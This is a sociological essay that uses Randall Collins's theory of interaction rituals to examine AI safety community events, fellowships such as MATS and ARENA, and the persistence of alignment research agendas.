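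The conversion comparison also fits the alumni less well than it first seems. CFAR profiled 22 of its highest-impact alumni, 12 of whom worked on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before their first workshop, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. For them, a workshop was more like a revival meeting for existing believers than a first conversion. Benya Fallenstein, for example, had collaborated with MIRI from Vienna but found the idea of leaving her doctorate unbearable. After a workshop in July 2013, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her see that her objections had solutions, and she went to work for MIRI. A decision like that can last after the mood behind it fades, because the new job brings daily contact with new colleagues.

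CFAR has not reported how many guests lost interest, so nobody can compare its dropout rate with that of religious converts. Salamon says that the alumni community was great fun in the early years but gradually became less invested and less trusting, which she blames partly on the passing of time and partly on poor organisation. In the new community she plans, each guest's membership would lapse after a year or two unless they volunteered, paid or made something for the others. She would also hold annual reunions. Like Collins, she treats belonging as something that runs out.

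CFAR also lets guests ask for a refund if, two weeks after getting home, they think the workshop was not worth it. If the emotional lift from the workshop had a half-life of three days, only about 4 per cent of it would remain by then. The share of guests who ask for a refund would therefore be a better guide to lasting value than surveys they fill in on the last day, although some dissatisfied guests will be too embarrassed to ask.

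### Lighthaven and its conferences

Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue that Lightcone runs in a former hotel, covers much of a city block. According to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025), a Lightcone company paid $16.5 million for the property. It has five buildings and a small park with rose bushes, stone fountains and enough artificial grass for 200 people. One building is named Bayes House after the eighteenth-century mathematician, and another is named Aumann Hall after a game theorist. The names are mild group symbols, since a visitor who recognises them already partly belongs to the group.

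Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent the summer of 2024 there as a MATS trainee, described to the *Times* the stone cherubs, the stained glass and a locked door with a sign reading "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". A mirror at the foot of the stairs reminded her of the Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote to teach his way of reasoning, which she had started reading at 14. She said it all felt "mythic". The house could not have affected her this way if she had not already known the story, so it seems to have recharged symbols that she first met on a screen. This fits Collins's account of symbols, except that he would expect the first charge to come from a gathering.

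Every spring, Lighthaven hosts LessOnline, a conference for bloggers and commenters from rationalist websites. Every Tuesday at 6:30 p.m., people gather there to read and discuss *The Sequences*, the essays by Yudkowsky that began the movement. If emotional energy decays as fast as Collins guessed, the Tuesday group should do more than the conference to sustain its members, even if no single meeting is memorable. The conference is probably better at introducing people who live far apart.

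The ILIAD conferences, first held at Lighthaven in 2024, bring together people who study alignment mathematically, including those who work on singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to how neural networks learn. Participants propose many of the sessions. In Collins's terms, ILIAD has a stronger barrier to outsiders than a general AI safety conference, because few of them could follow a proof, and its participants are more likely to attend closely to the same thing. But parallel sessions can also sort people into the research camps they came from. A follow-up could count participants' joint papers and new entrants to each approach, which would be better evidence of cohesion than a satisfaction score.

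FAR, the non-profit behind FAR Labs, takes its Alignment Workshops to the researchers instead. Its event page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, lists workshops in New Orleans in December 2023, then in Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore, San Diego and London, and in Seoul in July 2026. Each lasted one or two days, and they were about three to seven months apart.

The workshops are also highly selective. Lim, who attended the London meeting while on a fellowship, estimates in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied were invited. Applicants had to say whom they wanted to meet, and an app let participants book one-to-one conversations before they arrived. Lim had three or four a day. A good conversation between two people can be a strong ritual, but such a schedule mostly builds separate ties between pairs. It suits a workshop meant to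 help people find collaborators, and the Harvard experiment suggests that such meetings can do so.

### Secular Solstice and Petrov Day

Each December, hundreds of rationalists gather for the Secular Solstice, where they celebrate the longest night of the year with songs, stories and jokes. Bay Area venues have included a planetarium in the Oakland hills and a Berkeley music hall. Ray Arnold, who organised the first Secular Solstice, now works at Lighthaven. The celebration described in the *Times* opened with two singers performing "Uplift", a song that follows technology from the Stone Age to the settlement of space. Then Ozy Brennan, the master of ceremonies, listed nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI among present threats, and warned that if people fail, "100 percent of the children will die, and so will everyone else."

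The evening has most of Collins's ingredients for a ritual. Everyone faces the same stage and can see the others' mood move from pride to dread. Songs also let a crowd keep time together, as people did in the synchrony experiments, and people can take the ideas in the lyrics home and repeat them. The wider community had for years been producing the songs and in-jokes that Pace found missing from the Lightcone Offices, so many of the office's members may have felt they belonged to something larger than the office.

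It is unclear how such an evening would affect people. Some would probably leave determined to work harder on AI safety, and others would sleep badly. A guest who left with plenty of drive but no hope would fit Boyns and Luery's idea of negative emotional energy.

Petrov Day honours the decision of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, not to act on a warning of incoming American missiles on 26 September 1983. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Some rationalists mark the anniversary in small groups. In some years LessWrong has also given selected users the power to take down its front page, with the aim that nobody would use it. In 2020 someone posing as an administrator tricked a user into using it.

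Participants in the online version are not physically together and share no rhythm, so Collins would expect it to bind them weakly. It does have a barrier, since only selected users get the codes, and a mutual focus, since everyone can see whether the page is still up. It also has a symbol that members can violate. The reaction to a loyal member who deliberately pressed the button would show how seriously people took that symbol, much more than the reaction to a stranger's prank would.

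### Religious comparisons and changes of belief

The *Times* called Lighthaven a temple, compared the Tuesday readings to Bible study and described the rationalists' concerns about AI as "near-religious". It quoted Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, who said that religion is text, story and ritual and that all three apply here. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, told the paper that the movement was not far from a cult. He makes the wider comparison in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

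Cade Metz, who wrote the *Times* article, defended his wording in *My Interview with Cade Metz on His Reporting*. His interviewer, a LessWrong writer who has also criticised the community, objected that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith, and cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Metz replied that trends can stop, and that nobody knows how to get from present systems to ones that could destroy humanity. The interviewer also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the existential risk at more than 50 per cent and whose concern did not come from a novel about Harry Potter. Metz answered that many people with equal expertise disagree.

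Collins would accept the religious comparison without treating it as a criticism. Durkheim had already found the same processes in political parties and in loyalty to a flag, so the rationalists' annual singing shows that they have rituals, but not that their beliefs are false or that the singing produced them. Hinton's case shows only that someone can hold the belief without the ceremonies.

To find out whether a Solstice changes beliefs, researchers would have to ask people a week before the ceremony, the morning after and a month later how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If more people wanted tickets than the hall could hold, organizers could allocate them by lottery, and those who missed out would be the comparison group. The closest existing evidence is indirect. The CFAR alumni who worked on AI safety had all known about the subject before they attended. Keys's guests reported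 changes in confidence and motivation, but he did not ask what they believed about AI. If ceremonies resemble workshops in this respect, they may do more to keep believers active than to persuade anyone else.

People who arrive without the beliefs would be a better test. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a Berkeley gathering for online creators at the end of the eight-week Frame Fellowship. It was held on artificial grass at an event space popular with people worried about AI, which sounds like Lighthaven. The crowd hooted as Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research non-profit Palisade, came to the stage on inline skates. He told the creators that outsiders would not understand the field's technical terms, and that he has more success in bars and airports when he says, "I think we might all die."

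Most of the dozen or so fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Some had made videos about romance novels or climate change. But the fellowship required 60 per cent of their output during its eight weeks to deal with AI's effects on society, so those videos can't show whether they had changed their minds. The number of videos they make about AI six months after the requirement ended would be more informative. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She knew that the barrier had kept out much of her mostly female audience, though not her.

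A picnic in San Francisco had almost no barrier to outsiders. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* reported in October 2026 that a couple of dozen people from start-ups, big technology companies, non-profits and protest groups had met in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The organiser, Dony Christie, hoped that people from the companies might one day meet there and work out a deal. Some of the guests sat in a circle on a blanket and disagreed about whether safety is an engineering problem. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, agreed that it is. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

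Collins's ingredients for an interaction ritual do not include agreement, so the argument on the blanket could still have bound the picnickers together. The reporter found a sense of urgency in everyone she spoke to, but the picnic did not create it. Callender had already decided to spend the rest of his life on the problem, and Matthew Khoriaty had recently turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at about a third of the salary. They came to the park because they were worried, but an observer who met them only there could easily have thought the picnic caused their urgency.

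## Surveys and job counts from cohort fellowships

Cohort fellowships last longer than retreats, and their organisers record who applied, who got in and who finished, which offices rarely do. Most also ask alumni what they did afterwards. Fellowships should therefore be the best place in AI safety to look for lasting effects of meeting in person.

### How the programmes run

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs fellows with mentors for a research project. Its summer 2026 programme lasted twelve weeks and took place in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, fellows in 2024 spent only one to two hours a week with their mentors, wrote a research plan and presented their work at a closing symposium.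 About three quarters of fellows now stay on for another six to twelve months.

ARENA teaches the engineering skills that AI safety research needs. Its summer 2026 course ran for five weeks at LISA, the shared office in London. The first week was optional revision. Participants then spent a week each on the inner workings of language models, training by reward, and testing what models can do, and a final week on their own projects. Each day they attended a lecture and then wrote code in pairs. At least two guest speakers came each week.

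Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship in its Berkeley building. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes five months of full-time research with weekly mentoring and seminars, and daily shared meals.

All three programmes have a strong barrier to outsiders. ARENA received 571 applications and made 30 offers. It also reports selecting 35 people, which may include replacements for those who could not come. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. A language model screened the applications, scoring rubrics cut the largest research track to about 600, and mentors ranked the people who remained. About 120 got offers. Both programmes took roughly one applicant in 19, and everyone who arrives knows that the others got through the same process.

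Cohort fellowships create bodily presence through shared desks, meals and housing. In 2026, ARENA's participants stayed 40 minutes from the office, and several thought they would have bonded better if they had lived closer and spent more free time together.

Two people writing one program have to attend to the same thing, so pair programming should produce a mutual focus more reliably than a lecture does. ARENA's participants disagreed about pair programming more than about any other part of the course, though many called it the most valuable part. In Collins's payoff table, the less attentive of two people determines what both get, which may be why a poor partner spoils the day. ARENA asks everyone to fill in a two-minute form each evening, and software uses the answers to match people with the partners they work best with. If ARENA assigned partners at random for the first week, it could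 check whether a good pairing on Tuesday made people more confident on Wednesday.

A fixed end date gives the cohort a shared deadline and probably a shared mood. At the end of the summer 2025 programme, MATS (2025) invited ten teams to give talks, and all 98 fellows contributed to a poster session. The talks gave the audience a single focus, while the posters split people up, as they did at Harvard Medical School. Collins would expect the ten teams to leave with the most emotional energy, though they were presumably already doing well before the talks.

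As MATS has grown, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, report 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows to a mentor. The summer 2025 programme had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the 2026 programme had 120 fellows and about 100 mentors. A fellow who would once have shared a mentor with two others may now be their mentor's only fellow. Some mentors work together, but the small circle of pupils that Collins found around eminent philosophers must be less common at MATS than it was.

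### What participants say on the last day

All 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course answered its survey. They gave the value of being at LISA an average rating of 9.4 out of 10, and 21 of them gave it full marks. The teaching averaged 8.7 and enjoyment of the course 8.8. ARENA reported enjoyment ratings of 9.7 for the previous course, in early 2026, which had 29 participants, and 8.9 for the one before that, which had 27. MATS reports an average rating of 9.4 for a recent programme. These ratings are too close to the maximum to show which features of the programmes matter.

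ARENA asked participants what they had gained that was most valuable and sorted their written replies into 39 mentions: 18 of machine learning skills, 12 of personal connections, 5 of confidence and 4 of career prospects. Participants repeatedly said that they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. Four complained that the office had become crowded enough to hurt their concentration, although others enjoyed the bustle. One wrote that they could have learned the material almost as fast alone, and that the course had mainly provided the structure and motivation to do it.

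ARENA reported that participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them also rose, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. The rise was 0.4 on the previous course and, in 2025, from 7.9 to 8.4. But ARENA took the second measurement on the last day, when emotional energy should be near its peak, and by Collins's estimate nearly all of that lift would be gone a month later. Confidence that comes from skill should last longer. For example, participants' confidence that they could build a particular kind of game-playing system rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and they would presumably still know how to build one in July. If ARENA repeated both questions a month after the course, it could see whether participants' confidence in their choice of field fades faster than their confidence in their skills.

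### Counting alumni in AI safety jobs

MATS says that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent helped to found an organisation in the field. Such figures can depend heavily on who replies. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni replied, 46 per cent of those asked, and 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

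In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, roughly a quarter of the more than 450 people MATS had trained by then. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The results need even more caution because the published figures are inconsistent. The table shows between 83 and 100 per cent of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the summary beneath it gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also lists all 18 people in the most recent cohort as working at companies that build the most advanced models, and 94 per cent of them as working at AI safety organisations. Either the categories overlap or there was a coding error.

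Constellation says that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It does not state the cohort's size or how it got the figure.

ARENA reports that six of its 26 participants finished the summer 2026 course with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but that all six had their offers before the course began. Six others were going through hiring processes, two of which started because the participants were at LISA. At that point, ARENA could clearly claim to have contributed to two possible jobs.

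### If 60 of the 80 would have come anyway

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in the field, and 60 of the 100 would have done so without the programme. The programme then moved 20 people into the field, so the 80 per cent figure overstates its effect. If 75 would have worked in the field anyway, it moved five.

Even among the 20, not everyone moved because they shared a place. They also got training, a stipend, a line on their CVs and a reference from a mentor, all of which a remote programme could provide. If a remote programme with the same mentors and money would have moved 15 people, meeting in person accounts for the other five.

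In the MATS survey, 32 alumni said the program had given them better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a mentor's reference, 13 support from staff and 6 something else. Connections make up about a fifth of these answers, which would be four of the 20 people. This division is rough, because being together may also help people learn, and people can make connections online.

Nobody knows what share of fellows would have worked in AI safety without a fellowship, but it is probably large. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants already had work or research experience in AI safety. For Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation has looked for professionals with several years of full-time work in the field, and for juniors such as MATS alumni. Most such people would presumably still be in AI safety a year later if Astra had turned them down.

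The most careful estimate of how many people changed career because of a programme is for AI Safety Camp, which puts applicants into teams to work on research projects. The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which used public records to follow 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but at least one piece afterwards that was unrelated to the camp. Arb Research then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 4 of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 people who did not reply, it was pivotal for 1.6 per cent of all participants.

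So the same programme can appear to have moved 21, 17, 8 or 2 per cent of its participants. Arb Research preferred 8 per cent. This is well below the job shares MATS and Astra advertise, but it measures something different and concerns a shorter, cheaper programme.

### In person and online

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is the main remote alternative. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week on a mentor's project for three months, and the spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, according to SPAR. Like MATS, it selects its participants and runs for a fixed term. At the end, mentees present their work at a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

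The programmes count different things:

| Programme | Format | Latest places and applicants | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time, mostly in person | About 120 of 2,200 | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | 5 months, full-time, in person | No figure given | Over 80% of first cohort in full-time AI safety jobs |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time, in person | 30 of 571 | 6 of 26 had jobs, all offered beforehand |
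| SPAR | 3 months, part-time, remote | Over 500 of 6,000 | About 80 people in full-time jobs, across all Kairos programmes |
| AI Safety Camp, 4th to 6th | A few weeks, remote | 101 people followed | 8 plausibly changed career |

Each of these outcomes was measured differently, so the table cannot show whether meeting in person works better. Kairos's 80 people include members of the university groups it supports as well as SPAR mentees. Kairos found them with an automated search and checked each one by hand, while MATS relied at least partly on surveys. The in-person programmes are also full-time and pay their fellows, which would help people change career even if they worked remotely.

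AI Safety Camp could have allowed a comparison of in-person and online camps within one programme. At first, it ran an online study group followed by an intensive in-person research camp. Later camps took place entirely online, with coworking sprints and a final weekend of presentations. Arb Research chose three online camps partly because they varied less in location and organisation. This made its estimate cleaner but excluded participants in the in-person camps.

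Participants' opinions on meeting in person are mixed. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of people from the camp, expecting them to care whether they met in person. They did not much mind, and tended to think they would prefer the remote version, though they had not tried both. They also found mentors less useful than the interviewer had expected, because most mentors had little time for them. Someone who had done both the camp and MATS commented under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that MATS had affected them more, which they found unsurprising for a full-time, in-person programme.

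TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, comes closest to a fair comparison because it teaches ARENA's material in a different format. In 2025, participants in Sydney and Melbourne met on Saturdays for 14 weeks and worked in pairs, with a teaching assistant who joined remotely. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that 19 of 21 participants finished, and that they gave it 9.43 out of 10 on average when asked whether they would recommend it. Fifteen of the 19 were more motivated to work in AI safety than before. The programme cost about 900 Australian dollars per person.

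ARENA, which met daily, lost one of its 27 participants, and TARA, which met weekly, lost two of 21. The gap should have been larger if daily contact sustains people much better than weekly contact, as Collins's theory implies. But TARA held a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which people got back with a little extra if they finished, and it left out one of ARENA's hardest subjects. Both programmes lost a much smaller share than the third that the organisers of one remote course had planned for. People with experience of similar programmes had told them this would be respectable, according to *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*. The third was a target rather than the actual dropout rate, and many of the course's participants could not work on it full-time.

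Kairos runs both remote programmes and short residential workshops, so its judgement carries some weight. It concluded that the workshops are the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to start working on it full-time. CFAR's workshops seem to have done the same for its AI safety alumni. Kairos has not published the figures behind its conclusion, and it was recruiting staff to expand the workshops when it wrote this.

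### Staying with a mentor, a cohort or neither

Most of these outcomes concern whether people stay in the field, but cohesion depends on whether they keep working on the same approach. Someone who leaves a group of mathematicians to test models for an AI company, for example, still counts towards the 80 per cent.

Some fellows have stayed with their mentors. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during Astra and now runs a team there. Michael Chen worked with METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, then founded the AI Futures Project with him. Bhatt, Lifland and Dean have since become Astra mentors themselves, much like the chains of teachers and pupils that Collins traced among philosophers. But Constellation chose these examples for its website,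 and it tells applicants that many fellows are expected to join the organisations taking part. A job offer is a good reason to stay with a mentor, regardless of emotional energy.

On the 2024 timetable, a MATS fellow spent 10 to 20 hours with a mentor over ten weeks, and could easily have spent several hundred in the same building as the other fellows. If time together is what binds people, fellows should form stronger ties with each other than with their mentors, though Collins might object that an hour with an eminent teacher is worth many with a peer. The AI Safety Camp survey gives a few hints of ties between participants. The median respondent had been in touch with five other participants since the camp, probably mostly from their own team, and two respondents had started new collaborations on AI safety with people they met there. The survey covered both in-person and online camps,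 so it cannot show whether these ties depended on meeting in person.

The clearest evidence for a cohort effect would be alumni who had different mentors and employers but still wrote papers together three years later. Even then, the programme might only have introduced them to each other, as the Harvard poster sessions did for their attendees.

Alumni may also stay with neither. In that case the programme has probably given them skills, contacts and a commitment to AI safety in general. One former fellow told MATS in 2024 that they were "much more 'in the alignment world'" and expected this to make them work harder. The fellowship may have made AI safety itself a group symbol, as Collins could argue, but ritual would then explain why the field grows, not why some of its camps hold together. ARENA found that 18 of its 26 participants had at least partly changed their career goals during the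 course, so some programmes may loosen people's ties to the approach they arrived with.

An alumni survey could settle much of this by also asking whether alumni still work on their mentor's approach, whether they have written anything with the mentor in the past year, and whether they have written anything with a fellow who had a different mentor.

### Drawing lots for places

A lottery among borderline applicants would replace the guess of 60 with a measurement, and it need not lower the quality of the intake much. MATS found that information in applications explained about 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. A programming test predicted who was admitted but not how highly mentors rated them. These figures cover only admitted applicants, who are more alike than the whole applicant pool, so they cannot show that choosing at random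 from everyone would work. They suggest, however, that the order of candidates near the cut-off is partly luck. SPAR likewise tells unsuccessful applicants that the difference between them and those accepted can be small.

MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Suppose it had given its strongest 60 applicants places as usual and drawn lots for the other 60 places among 120 people whom mentors were happy to take. If 80 per cent of the winners and 60 per cent of the losers were working in the field two years later, the estimated effect of the programme would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 36. Three such cohorts would narrow the interval to about 11 to 29. Staff should follow both groups through public records, as Arb Research did, because people who lost a lottery have little reason to answer a survey. Some losers would join ARENA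 or Astra instead, so the comparison would understate the effect of MATS relative to no fellowship at all.

This lottery would measure the effect of the whole fellowship. To isolate the effect of working in person, a programme would have to assign desks by lottery among people it had already admitted. Fellows in OpenAI's safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, can work at Constellation or remotely. Comparing those who chose each option would reintroduce selection bias, but OpenAI could randomly assign fellows willing to do either. MATS could do the same where a mentor has no preference.

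Job counts would be a poor outcome measure for this second lottery. If presence raises the share of alumni in the field from 75 to 80 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but MATS takes only about 120 at a time. It would be better to measure what presence should change most directly, such as whether fellows still talk to each other, start projects together and feel confident a month after the programme ends.

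Kairos could run a larger version, since it has the remote mentees and the workshops. It expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people between June and November 2026. If it offered 180 similar places by lottery to 500 SPAR mentees at the start of a round, it could compare the 180 invited mentees with the other 320 and estimate a difference in any yes-or-no outcome to within about nine percentage points. Collins thinks people who have met in person keep up their ties online fairly easily, so the invited mentees should stay in touch with each other more than the rest after the round ends. Some invited mentees would be unable to travel, but Kairos should still count them as invited, because people who can get away for a week can probably also change jobs more easily.

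## Alignment camps compared by how they met and whether they lasted

A fellowship's records track individuals, so they cannot show whether a camp lasted after its members moved on. Since 2023, researchers connected with Arb Research, which assessed AI Safety Camp, have published a yearly list of the technical research agendas in AI safety, with some of the people working on each. This list is closer to a record of camps, because an agenda is a line of research with its own aim and method, and most camps have one or two.

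### What became of the agendas of 2023

The first list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), includes any agenda its compiler had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) updates that list, setting aside agendas with no public output that year and adding new ones. The third list, by Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025.

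The 2023 list has four sections on lines of research and a fifth on organisations that make several bets at once. It contains 48 agendas if we leave out the fifth section and a note on evaluations meant to support regulation, and count activation engineering, which appears twice, only once. We count an agenda as clearly continuing if a later list keeps its heading or describes the same method or question under a new one. In the 2024 list, 38 clearly continued. In the 2025 list, 26 clearly continued, six may continue within a broader heading, and 16 had no heading. Anyone can redo the sorting using the technical names in the table.

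| In the 2025 list | Agendas from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Same heading, or nearly (12) | Capability evaluations, red-teaming, concept-based interpretability, causal abstractions, activation engineering, developmental interpretability, control evaluations, mild optimisation, supervising AIs that improve AIs, learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory, natural abstractions |
| Same work, new name (14) | Model anomalies, ambitious mechanistic interpretability, prosaic alignment, safety scaffolds, indirect deception monitoring, externalised reasoning oversight, weight editing, social-instinct AGI, reward learning, DeepMind's scalable alignment, open agency architecture, provably safe systems, ARC Theory, FOCAL |
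| Perhaps inside a broader heading (6) | Interactions between language models, Redwood's anomaly detection, Anthropic and New York University's oversight work, hierarchical agency, understanding optimisation, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| No heading (16) | EleutherAI's interpretability, Leap, imitation learning, out-of-distribution behaviour, concept extrapolation, Superalignment, cyborgism, Elicit, Conjecture's cognitive emulation, QACI, causal foundations, the "sharp left turn" group, shard theory, boundaries, disempowerment formalism, performative prediction |

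The compiler of the 2023 list recalled that the active agendas had changed completely in the previous five years, and guessed that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. Turnover has been slower than that so far. If agendas keep disappearing at the rate of the first two years, between 10 and 17 of the 48 will be left after five years, depending on how we count the six whose status is unclear.

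Some of the 16 are probably still active. Ten agendas that had a heading in 2024 lost it in 2025, and five of those were listed under the name of an organisation, such as EleutherAI or Elicit. Arb Research says it organised the 2025 list less around charismatic people and more around types of solution, so a group could carry on and still lose its heading. It also made a separate list of organisations that were active but had published nothing. An idea may also keep its heading after the people who started it have left.

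People working alone are easy to miss. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what this might mean for AI, was on the 2023 list but not in the first version of the 2024 one. He mentioned this in the comments under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and the reviewers put him back. Under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader complained that the three papers listed for their group had invented titles, apparently produced by a language model the reviewers had used to help with the list, so the headings are safer to count than the papers beneath them.

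### Agendas with a workplace and agendas without one

Fifteen of the 48 agendas belonged mainly to one employer or university laboratory, so most of the people working on them could share a workplace. Redwood Research had three of these agendas and a Prague research group had two. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Leap, Elicit, Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Carnegie Mellon University had one each. Another eleven agendas, such as red-teaming, are methods so widespread that they belong to no single camp. The remaining 22 were small, and the people working on them were scattered.

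| Agendas in 2023 | Total | Clearly continued in 2025 | Unclear | No heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main workplace | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Scattered | 22 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Widespread methods | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Scattered agendas lost their headings in 45 per cent of cases and workplace agendas in 27 per cent, a difference in the direction Collins would predict. The gap nearly disappears if the six unclear agendas are counted as lost, which makes the figures 55 per cent and 53 per cent. Even on the count more favourable to Collins, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 12 points in favour of the scattered agendas to 49 points in favour of the workplaces. Reliably detecting a true gap of 18 points would take about 110 agendas of each kind, and the whole 2025 list has about 70.

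Most of the 15 agendas with an employer also had salaries, while many of the scattered ones relied on small grants. Performative prediction, for instance, had one researcher and $33,200 in funding. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of meeting with those of funding.

Size does not seem to explain which scattered agendas survived. By the reviewers' rough estimates, seven of the ten that clearly continued had three people or fewer in 2023, as did five of the ten that lost their headings. But several of the survivors had only one or two people. Byrnes worked alone and had no colleagues in his camp to fall out with or drift away from, so his persistence reflects his determination and funding. Studying cohesion requires camps with several members.

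### Six camps side by side

The table compares six camps on the conditions that are important in Collins's theory and in rival theories. The sums are those the reviewers found in public announcements for 2023 and 2024, except for OpenAI's, which is the reviewers' estimate of the value of its computing.

| Camp | Where members met | Who could join | Shared vocabulary | Money | Best-known people | State in late 2025 |
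|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI's Berkeley office, later conferences | People MIRI hired, later anyone who could follow | Embedded agency, finite factored sets | MIRI until 2024 | Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski | Team ended, research continues elsewhere |
| Singular learning theory | Regular online seminars, in person from 2023 | Anyone, later Timaeus's staff | Phase transitions, degeneracy | $700,050 | Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland | Continuing |
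| Shard theory | Berkeley | A small team and its trainees | Shards | Over $581,458 | Alex Turner, Quintin Pope | Name fading, methods in use |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Mostly at a distance | A few mathematicians | Infra-Bayesianism | $123,000 | Vanessa Kosoy | Continuing, very small |
| EleutherAI | A public chat server | Anyone, plus paid staff | Little of its own | $2.6 million | Stella Biderman, Nora Belrose | No heading, people active elsewhere |
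| Superalignment | OpenAI's offices, every working day | OpenAI staff | Weak-to-strong generalisation | About $100 million in computing | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Dissolved in 2024 |

The boundaries between camps are blurred. Arb Research groups work into agendas by shared methods, shared aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and it can list one person under several agendas. EleutherAI never had a single view of alignment, so it only loosely counts as a camp. Kosoy's group is hardly bigger than a research partnership.

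### Camps that shared an office and came apart

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to help align stronger systems. The reviewers thought the team had about 30 people. Its members had one employer, two famous leaders, a goal of their own and a strict barrier to outsiders, so the conditions were excellent in Collins's terms. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months.

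The team's end shows that a shared office alone cannot keep a camp going, but it had little to do with whether the team's meetings worked. Sutskever and Leike had left. A commenter under the 2024 review recalled from press coverage that Leike had accused the company of missing its computing commitments even before the team dissolved. The members may have been devoted to each other, but OpenAI controlled their salaries, computers and building, and could reassign everyone.

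People in the same comments also disagreed about whether the agenda had ended with the team. The commenter had seen nothing new from OpenAI aimed at an automated alignment researcher. One of the reviewers replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science group, which shared some members with the old team, was continuing relevant work, and that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI and listed Leike at Anthropic.

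The Superalignment team's best-known technical idea outlived it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and check how much of the stronger model's ability remains despite the poor supervision. The website version of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has an entry on the idea, which estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on it and names Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek. None of them was among the four people the reviewers had named for Superalignment in 2023, and Belrose came from EleutherAI, the online collective. As with the Resilience Alliance, people who had never met with the group could use its idea.

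Agent foundations researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had much longer to benefit from meeting. They studied idealised agents mathematically. *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant, one of the field's central texts, is about how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. MIRI was a small organisation in Berkeley, and few outsiders could follow the researchers' vocabulary. In 2021 MIRI publicly discussed whether to leave Berkeley. By the end of 2024 the agent foundations team was no longer part of MIRI, and the reviewers described MIRI as a governance organisation, outside the scope of their list.

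The members had drifted apart intellectually well before the team ended. In *Research Reflections*, Demski looks back on ten years in AI safety and describes partnerships that began with a sense of a common project and slowly diverged. He thinks this happens because the field has no agreed standard of progress, so researchers have to follow their own taste, and any two of them eventually disagree about it deeply enough to part ways.

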